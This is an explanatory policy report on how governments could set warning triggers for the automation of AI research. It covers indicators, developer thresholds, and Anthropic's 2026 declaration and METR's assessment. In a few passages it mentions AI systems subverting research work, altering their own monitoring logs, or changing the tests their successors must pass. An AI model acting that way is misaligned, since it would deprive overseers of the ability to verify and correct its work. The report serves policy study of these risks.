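# Government early warning and escalation triggers for the automation of AI research

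## What a government warning trigger is, and why AI research might need one

A government warning trigger for AI research is a rule, written in advance, that sets out how a government will respond if the automation of AI research reaches a defined level. AI research is automated to the extent that AI systems, rather than people, do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Some researchers think this automation could set off an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A trigger is meant to give governments warning of such an acceleration, and a plan for it, while they can still act.

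The process has four steps. Someone measures an indicator, a quantity such as the share of research tasks that AI completes. Someone with the authority to do so then decides that AI research has reached a milestone, a level fixed beforehand. The developer notifies the government, and the government responds as it had prepared to. In a hypothetical case, a law might set the milestone at AI systems completing half of a company's research projects without human help, give the company three days to report it, and require a regulator to send inspectors within a month. Every number in this example is debatable, and any step can fail. The company may count the wrong thing, judge itself just short of the milestone, or notify an office that has no power to act.

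Chan and colleagues trace the worry behind such rules to Alan Turing in 1951 and to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process. The policy idea came much later, with the if-then commitments of 2023 and 2024, in which AI companies promised that if a model showed a given dangerous ability, they would have given protections in place or hold the model back. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of their own. A government trigger has the same if-then form but gives the state a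 duty to respond.

"Recursive self-improvement" is a poor term to write into a law because people define it differently. Two economists, in a note for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), found that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, which began years ago, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which has not happened yet.

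### The feedback loop and what slows it

AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which can do more of the work and do it faster, so the workforce grows again. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large the AI part of this workforce could be. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) a day, and in one set of tests AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would fill a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would cover the daily work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they put the AI workforce at between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

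Older technologies also have feedback loops. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps produce better chips. Chan and colleagues see automated AI research as different because people would do less and less of the work between one improvement and the next. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

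They name four frictions that work against the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inherently take time.

Diminishing returns have the most developed theory. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the research effort that goes into improving it. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, effort grows in step with *A*, because better software means more or better AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* then varies as A^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ is larger than β. Economists write the ratio λ/β as *r*. When *r* is above 1 progress speeds up, and when it is below 1 progress fades. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in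 three subfields of AI, enough in the model for a tenfold faster pace within about a year and a half. The uncertainty is wide, though. In two of the three subfields the 90% interval reaches well below 1. The history behind the estimates is also one in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress that they credit to ideas may have come from hardware.

Researchers need compute to run experiments that test their ideas. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion, but nobody has shown whether they must. Data constrains some fields more than others. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, but in biology they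 would often have to wait for slower and more expensive results from the physical world.

Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the bottleneck from hard-to-automate tasks, but there is no data on which tasks will stay hard. The main slow process is long training runs, which can take three months or more. Developers might get around them by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how far that could go. They conclude only that a coherent path to an intelligence explosion exists and that the evidence so far is consistent with it.

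### Where things stood in late 2026

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These are the company's own numbers, and Tom's Hardware described the code figures as unaudited.

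In November, METR gave an outside estimate of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, after its staff spent eleven weeks working there with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster scaling of training compute as the cause. People still directed the research. Days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

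### The case for doubt

More code does not necessarily mean faster research progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. In April, its staff had estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make the company indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without them, which it considers very unlikely. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster programming does not provide.

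The effect could be smaller than METR's estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The benchmark speed-up falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. That may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

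A separate doubt is whether the loop can keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would accelerate AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it occurs when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how far algorithms improve as research effort grows, which they put at about 1;
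- the response of AI capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI, which nobody has measured well.

The unmeasured quantity therefore has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those sixteen points, the gain was about 9% a point. Exceeding the threshold would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive.

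Cunningham and colleagues first published their paper in July, before METR's report, but the later findings do not overturn it. Anthropic employees using the company's strongest internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the model is presumably well over sixteen points past the starting line. A doubled pace also does not prove that the loop is self-sustaining, since a company can speed up while it is still adding staff and computers. The higher values of *r* do not conflict with the 9% either, because they describe a world after full automation, while the 9% describes the partial automation of the past two years.

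The acceleration could also be real and then stall. AI systems are likely to help most where a change is cheap to test. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, gives the examples of prompting, where agents may do well, and initial training, where they may struggle because feedback is slow and expensive. Some of the easy gains are also limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Progress might also stay narrow, with AI rapidly getting better at optimising algorithms but not at the messier work that drives the wider economy. Governments would then have more time, but a narrow acceleration would be strongest in software and mathematics, and better software skills can mean better hacking.

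All of this is a strong argument against claiming that an explosion is certain, but a weaker one against preparing for it. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In their note for METR, two of them add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. Forecasts have also been too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

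### Why governments would prepare their responses first

Chan and colleagues see benefits in an intelligence explosion, including earlier medical cures, but also three dangers. AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. People could lose oversight of systems they no longer build themselves. And a company, a state or one branch of a government could gain a lead large enough to escape the usual checks on its power.

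To judge how strong the loop is, an outsider would need to know how a developer divides its spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, but developers do not routinely publish this. METR was invited to see more than most outsiders, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A public authority with a right to the information would not depend on a company's decision to disclose it.

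Developers also use their models internally before releasing them, so automation could go a long way before anyone outside noticed. The models behind the speed-up METR described were unreleased, and Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, and an intelligence explosion would by definition pack years of progress into months. A legislature that waited for proof would probably act too late for its law to help. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that governments must make their preparations now and activate them as evidence comes in. The argument depends on AI progress being that fast. If the feedback loop turns out to be weak or halting, ordinary legislation could keep up, and the main loss would be the cost of the monitoring and planning.

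The paper sets three priorities for policymakers:

- Obtain visibility into the automation of AI research. Governments could require companies to report standard indicators to them and to independent auditors, and could place assessors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants.
- Develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. The options include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, means of pausing particular work in data centres, and tools for verifying international agreements.
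- Prepare to adapt. This covers emergency response plans, the careful use of AI in government work, legal limits on the state's own use of AI, and defences such as better medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats.

The authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so some of the people calling for mandatory reporting work for companies that would have to report. They acknowledge that delay has downsides, and that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. They do not say what level of automation should trigger any of these measures. They write that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one is a matter for future work.

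## Which milestones could set off a warning

A trigger has to depend on something an official can check, and nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to check for one. Milestones that could be used instead fall into five groups: what AI systems can do in tests, how much of the work of AI research they do, how fast AI is improving, whether AI could replace the researchers, and single events such as a model training its successor without a person's approval.

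A useful milestone leaves lead time, meaning that the warning comes while a response can still work. It is also one that outsiders can verify and the company can't easily manipulate. These aims conflict. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes leading from trailing indicators. Test results are leading indicators, because a model can usually do a task before a company relies on it for that task. Signs from inside companies are trailing indicators, but they show what AI is actually doing there.

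### Task ability

The best-known test result is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put it at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. In May 2026, METR said only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR's January 2026 data showed the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months.

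Toner and colleagues think a high degree of automation probably requires AI that can reliably complete tasks that take people several months. In March 2026, METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings from 16. If task length doubles every four months, a model would reach 500 hours in late 2027. This projection is rough and starts from a lower bound, and success half the time is well short of "reliably". It does suggest that a milestone set at one-week tasks, for example, would give more than a year of warning. On the same trend, however, models would have passed that milestone around August 2026, and METR's tasks could not have confirmed it.

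Benchmarks of research skill have a similar gap at the top. Toner and colleagues describe the work of AI research as a ladder, from software and hardware engineering through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership. They knew of several benchmarks for the lowest rung, a few for the next and none for the upper two. Realistic tests of the upper rungs would need a company's own code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and any that became public might end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. Good evidence about the top rung may arrive only shortly before full automation, so the workshop's partial remedy is to time how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next.

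The main advantage of these tests over the other families is that outsiders can run them on any released model, though they need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. A developer could lower its model's score to avoid a trigger by testing it with poor tools or too little computing power, or raise the score to impress customers by training the model on similar tasks. Test designers also prefer clean tasks with clear answers, whereas much research has a vague goal, a large context and results that are hard to judge. A model could therefore pass a milestone in tests but be much less useful in a real laboratory.

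### The share of work that AI does

A milestone based on the share of merged code written by AI would now be of little use to a government. Anthropic put its own share at over 80% in May 2026. Going from 80% to 100% would be an increase of only a quarter, but the effect on research might be anything from trivial to enormous.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more ambitious because it tracks the share of research that Claude "leads" under high-level human supervision, which had reached 26% by August 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the models being assessed helped produce the assessment. The rise to 26% took less than half a year, so a government that received the figure once a year could have missed the entire rise.

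The share of research that AI leads depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a company divides its research into 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 take a person an hour each and the other 74 take ten hours each, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours (26 of 766). Splitting large AI-led projects into small tasks would raise the share of tasks without changing the work. A company could lower that share just as easily by naming an employee as the lead on projects where the employee does little of the work.

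Other measures are harder to relabel. Toner and colleagues suggest looking at how a company divides its research budget among staff, AI agents and computing power, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. A company that gives scarce computing power to an AI's ideas presumably trusts the AI's judgment. They also suggest tracking how often people review or correct AI work, and how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Hiring patterns are less useful, because AI could reduce researchers' role before the company changed whom it hires.

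*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, proposes a wider set of metrics. Some track the extent of automation, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour and how researchers divide their time. Others track its effects, including whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities, whether people can still oversee the work, and how often AI systems subvert it. These last metrics matter for a warning because a company could lose control of important work even if it has automated less than a company that remains in control.

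Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. The models of that period were far weaker, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap of almost 40 percentage points between the perceived and measured effects is a good reason not to base a legal trigger on a survey. METR likewise treated Anthropic employees' recent estimates of a twelvefold gain as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The employees had put little effort into their answers, and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

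### The thresholds that developers have written

The leading developers' safety policies already include milestones for research automation. These milestones are based more on AI replacing researchers and on the pace of progress than on test scores.

| Developer and version | Replacement of researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at up to about five times the cost | Double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly in large part because of automation |
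| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the equivalent of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |

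OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed their wording since the dates shown. Anthropic has repeatedly changed the AI research threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025 into the automation of entry-level research and a dramatic acceleration, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the definition again in April and July. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

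The three companies' thresholds would trigger warnings at very different points. Anthropic's doubling would come well before OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, though OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, which requires only a good assistant. Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially", which leaves it the most room for judgment. Its replacement test is easier to meet than Anthropic's in one respect, because automating a single team could be enough, while Anthropic requires AI that could replace the entire research staff.

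None of these definitions comes with a fixed test for whether it has been met. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced pre-specified tests with a reasoned case about how far a model is from a threshold, because tests written in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. That is sensible for a company that wants to judge its own models accurately. But with a government trigger, the company, the regulator and perhaps a court must also be able to agree on whether it has fired.

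### The pace of progress

The pace of AI progress is the most direct milestone to measure, because faster progress is the danger itself. In an early proposal, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought sets the danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means everything except additional computing power, such as better algorithms, data and tools. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would now halve every four, falling eightfold in a year.

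Davidson wants the warning to come earlier, from either of two signs:

- Within 18 months, the company's software has improved as much as it would have in three years at the 2020–23 pace, and AI is a plausible cause.
- AI can handle so many research tasks by itself that a tripling of the pace might be close.

The task test covers the case where progress jumps so suddenly that a doubling of its pace gives no useful warning. It might consist of ten research tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do five of them could not plausibly triple the pace of progress. A company that saw either sign would pause development unless it already had strong protections, including security against state hackers and an outside body that approves major decisions. Davidson calls the note rough and is not confident about its methods.

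The 18-month window makes a false alarm from a lucky streak less likely, but it delays the warning. Suppose the pace climbs steadily to three times its old level over 18 months. Its average over the period is double the old pace, so the company completes three years' worth of progress just as it reaches the danger threshold, which leaves no lead time. Davidson also allows a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, when AI is very likely to be the cause. With the same steady climb, that test would be met after 12 months, when the pace is about 2.3 times the old one, and would leave six months to act.

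Anthropic deals with the delay by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one that it has observed. In November 2026 it relied on an expectation. Zinner quotes a stock-market filing in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated the day before about its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true. An expectation gives more notice than a measurement, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and two honest forecasters can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already met the threshold, almost four months before the company's declaration.

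Anthropic's doubling is also a higher bar than it looks, because the company counts all progress in AI capabilities, including progress from more computing power. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate in one year. With these illustrative numbers, Anthropic's milestone for total progress is the same as Davidson's danger threshold for software, not his earlier warning sign.

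Companies can affect the measured pace by choosing which benchmarks to use, which models to include and when to train. The choice of models currently matters a great deal. Zvi notes that Anthropic's own estimate of its speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to METR's 1.9 once METR had included the latest unreleased models. Pace can also fall for good reasons. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such a delay reduces the year's progress without reducing how fast the company could go. A rule based on pace alone might therefore lift a warning just when a company had shown restraint, even though its AI was as capable of research as before.

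### How the baseline decides the answer

"Twice as fast" is meaningful only with a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline makes a large difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year (15 ÷ 1.9).

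More recently, the top score went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. Whether this is a doubling depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Points a year | Needed for a doubling | Recent pace relative to baseline | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 16 | 2.0 times | Yes, just |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 10 | 20 | 1.6 times | No |
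| After April 2024 | 15 | 30 | 1.1 times | No |

Every row uses the same data, so without misreporting anything, a company that disliked the consequences of a trigger would argue for the last row, and a regulator that wanted to act would argue for the first. The comparison also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point near the bottom, which nobody can establish from the scores alone.

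A moving baseline creates a different problem. If a law compared each year with the year before, and the pace rose by 40% every year, no single year would show a doubling, even though after five years the pace would be more than five times its starting level. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's use of 2024, avoids this but can become outdated. If progress sped up for reasons unrelated to automation, a fixed baseline would still count the speed-up.

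Anthropic's definition addresses this by requiring the new rate to be double both of two quantities. One is the rate that the company would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over an extended period, which it defines as at least three generations of models. In symbols, the milestone requires

new rate ≥ 2 × max(expected rate, fastest earlier rate)

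Applied to the Epoch figures, this would normally set the baseline at 15 points a year and the milestone at 30. The recent rate of 16 would fall far short. But if AI was already contributing significantly to research during the fast period after April 2024, that period would no longer qualify. The baseline could fall to 8, and 16 points a year would be just enough. Instead of arguing about which years to use, people would argue about when AI's help became significant, which the company is in the best position to know. Oddly, the earlier someone thinks automation began, the easier the milestone is to reach.

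The July revision also ruled out measuring acceleration against the pace expected without AI. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 8 points a year without AI, but AI's help kept it at 15. AI would have nearly doubled the pace, yet the trend would look flat. Anthropic decided that such a case does not count, even if AI's effect is dramatic, because a steady trend may just continue, and the threshold is meant to catch progress that is likely to keep accelerating. That is a reasonable choice for detecting an explosion, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without reaching the milestone on pace. A government worried about losing oversight, rather than about speed, would need a separate trigger.

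METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as in a fairly recent baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, still concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the figures showed Anthropic had crossed its threshold, four days before the company announced its own conclusion.

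The baseline hardly matters for OpenAI's "Critical" level because the threshold is so high. Five times a rate of 15 points a year would be 75 points a year, while the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41 points over three and a half years. A government that waited for progress that fast before preparing would have very little time left.

### Replacing the researchers

Replacing researchers is an easy milestone to explain to legislators, because people understand what it means for a machine to do a person's job. OpenAI also uses job titles for its public goals. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than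 half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A job title is a poor guide to what has changed, though. Most people would not picture an intern who needs help with most half-day tasks, and outsiders have no standard for judging when an intern has become a researcher. Anthropic's wording is stricter because it requires AI to be able to replace the whole research staff. By all accounts, AI cannot yet do that. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

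Full replacement also makes a late warning, because by the time AI can do everything that a research staff does, people no longer slow the feedback loop. The milestone might even move further away as AI improves. In one scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do. Research becomes much faster and the researchers' jobs change, but AI still cannot fully replace them. A company with even one specialist whom AI could not replace would not meet the milestone.

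Partial versions of a milestone would give earlier warning. A regulator could ask a company to run one research team for a month with AI in place of half its engineers, and compare its results with a normal team's. The trial would place some burden on the company, and the company could choose an unsuitable team, but the result would be far more informative than a job title. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding protections attached.

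### Events

A milestone can also be a single event. The classic example, which has not happened yet, is an AI system designing and training its successor without a person approving the steps. An inspector could in principle confirm such an event from a company's logs, without needing a baseline or an index.

Most of the difficulty is in defining the milestone. Companies already use AI to write training code, generate data and grade answers, and people already approve long chains of AI work after a quick look. If a manager clicks "approve" before each run, a person has formally authorised the successor, even if nobody understood what the run involved. A company could also divide the work among several systems, none of which trains a successor alone. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, asks how to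 tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

Basing milestones on how AI systems are configured is more promising than waiting for one dramatic event. A regulator could write a milestone for which system can start a training run, how much computing power it can use, whether it can change the tests its successor must pass, or whether a person can stop it. For example, a company might have to report the first time an AI system launches a training run above a given size without a person having reviewed the plan. That could happen well before a fully autonomous successor exists, and it would be harder to disguise than a change in a percentage.

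Anthropic's policy already contains something close to an event-based trigger. If the company uses an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, its next risk report must cover that model. The company also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, under the heading "eyes on everything". These logs would make it much easier to verify that such an event had happened, provided that outsiders could read them and the AI systems being monitored could not alter them.

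Such definitions are becoming more urgent. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay of 30 November 2026 for legislation that would limit recursive self-improvement, among other things.

### When the same data fit an explosion and a plateau

A central finding of the CSET workshop was that better measurement may still not reveal where the trend is heading. Toner and colleagues describe how people who expect rapid progress towards superintelligence and people who expect a plateau can each explain away evidence that seems to favour the other view.

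Suppose AI takes over half of the work in a research process whose steps happen one after another, and does that half almost instantly. Research is then twice as fast. If AI's share rises to 75%, research becomes four times as fast, and at 90% it becomes ten times as fast. But if AI cannot do any of the remaining half, research stays at double its original speed however good AI becomes at the rest, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. When research first reaches double speed, every indicator is the same in both cases, because they differ in tasks that nobody has yet tried to automate.

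More data on the half of tasks already automated would not settle whether AI will automate the rest. Optimists expect it to, because AI is taking over tasks quickly. Sceptics reply that AI took over the easiest tasks first, the ones with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. If no bottleneck has appeared, that may be because none exists or because AI has not reached it yet. When AI fails at something, such as operating a mouse and keyboard, sceptics blame a lack of general intelligence and optimists blame inadequate software tools, so both can wait for the next model without changing their minds.

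Several indicators are more useful than one, provided they can give conflicting signals. If test scores rise while researchers keep finding new tasks that only people can do, the plateau or a steady human role becomes more likely. If scores rise while computing power shifts towards AI-designed experiments, humans make fewer corrections and overall progress speeds up, that would point towards an explosion. How quickly AI learns tasks outside its training is also a useful indicator, because it bears on whether skill at AI research would carry over to fields such as biology and manufacturing. If it does not, governments might have some time after AI research is automated before it has large effects elsewhere.

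Adding more indicators helps much less when they share a flaw. Time horizons, research benchmarks and the Epoch index all favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade, so they could all be too high for the same reason. Code shares, Anthropic's automation index and staff surveys all come from the company being assessed. Extra indicators also give both sides more to choose from when they argue over whether a milestone has been reached, unless the rule fixes in advance how many indicators must show that it has.

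A more sensible arrangement would use different indicators for different purposes. Time horizons and research benchmarks change first, and outsiders can check them on released models, so they could prompt closer inspection with little effort. Spending, delegation and logs from inside the company could then show whether AI was really doing the research. Comparing the pace of research with a baseline recorded in advance could confirm that AI was speeding it up. These indicators would not settle whether an explosion or a plateau came next. A government does not need to know that before inspecting a company whose research has doubled in speed, but it would need stronger evidence before using emergency powers.

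## Who decides that a milestone has been reached

Frontier developers currently decide for themselves whether they have reached a milestone in the automation of AI research. This decision, called certification, can matter as much as the wording of the milestone, because the evidence could often support either answer. Anthropic is the best-documented case. On 14 August 2026 it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and on 10 November it told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubling. Between those dates, METR examined the company's internal data and interpreted some of it differently than the company had.

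### How Anthropic reached its decision

Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. It also lets senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust block major advances in capability, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its August report, which covered events up to 15 July, the company rated the risk from automated research as "low". It did so less confidently than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because models now scored near the maximum on its best tests of research tasks. The trust could have requested an outside review of the report but did not, as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

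The next statements came in the paperwork for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph in the prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to investors:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
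- On 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in time before.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It removed the sentence about current models.

METR published its findings on 5 November, between the second and third versions. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic reported that the model had not met the threshold but described this finding as uncertain.

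In the final version, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It said only that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers had to find the news in an amended risk warning in a share prospectus. US securities law makes a company liable to investors if its prospectus misstates or omits something important, which may explain why the declaration appeared there first.

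One government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), received the declaration because companies file their prospectuses with it. SEC staff check what companies tell investors and have no duty to judge whether an AI system is dangerous. They had been receiving confidential drafts since 1 June, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, but the drafts can't have contained the declaration, since on 2 November Anthropic still described the threshold as something it might soon meet. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic told AI officials in any government before it told investors.

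The amendment of 10 November also set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The sale in mid-November raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares, TV3's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą* reports. That is about $83 a share, above the top of the range. Many things affect a share price, but the declaration evidently did not deter investors.

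A company that announces that its pace of progress has doubled is both giving a safety warning and telling investors that its product is improving faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to rivals. A developer could therefore be tempted to declare a milestone early to investors and late to regulators. A government that relied on company declarations would have to allow for bias in both directions.

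Anthropic's policy attaches some plans to the threshold. Besides keeping central logs, the company intends to do ambitious security research and systematically assess its models' alignment. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It later postponed training its next model, but the declaration did not oblige any government to respond, because the threshold was the company's own.

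### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and scores for unreleased models. They also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers who METR believed knew most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

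METR's headline estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff did not all agree, although most who worked on the project thought a doubling likely.

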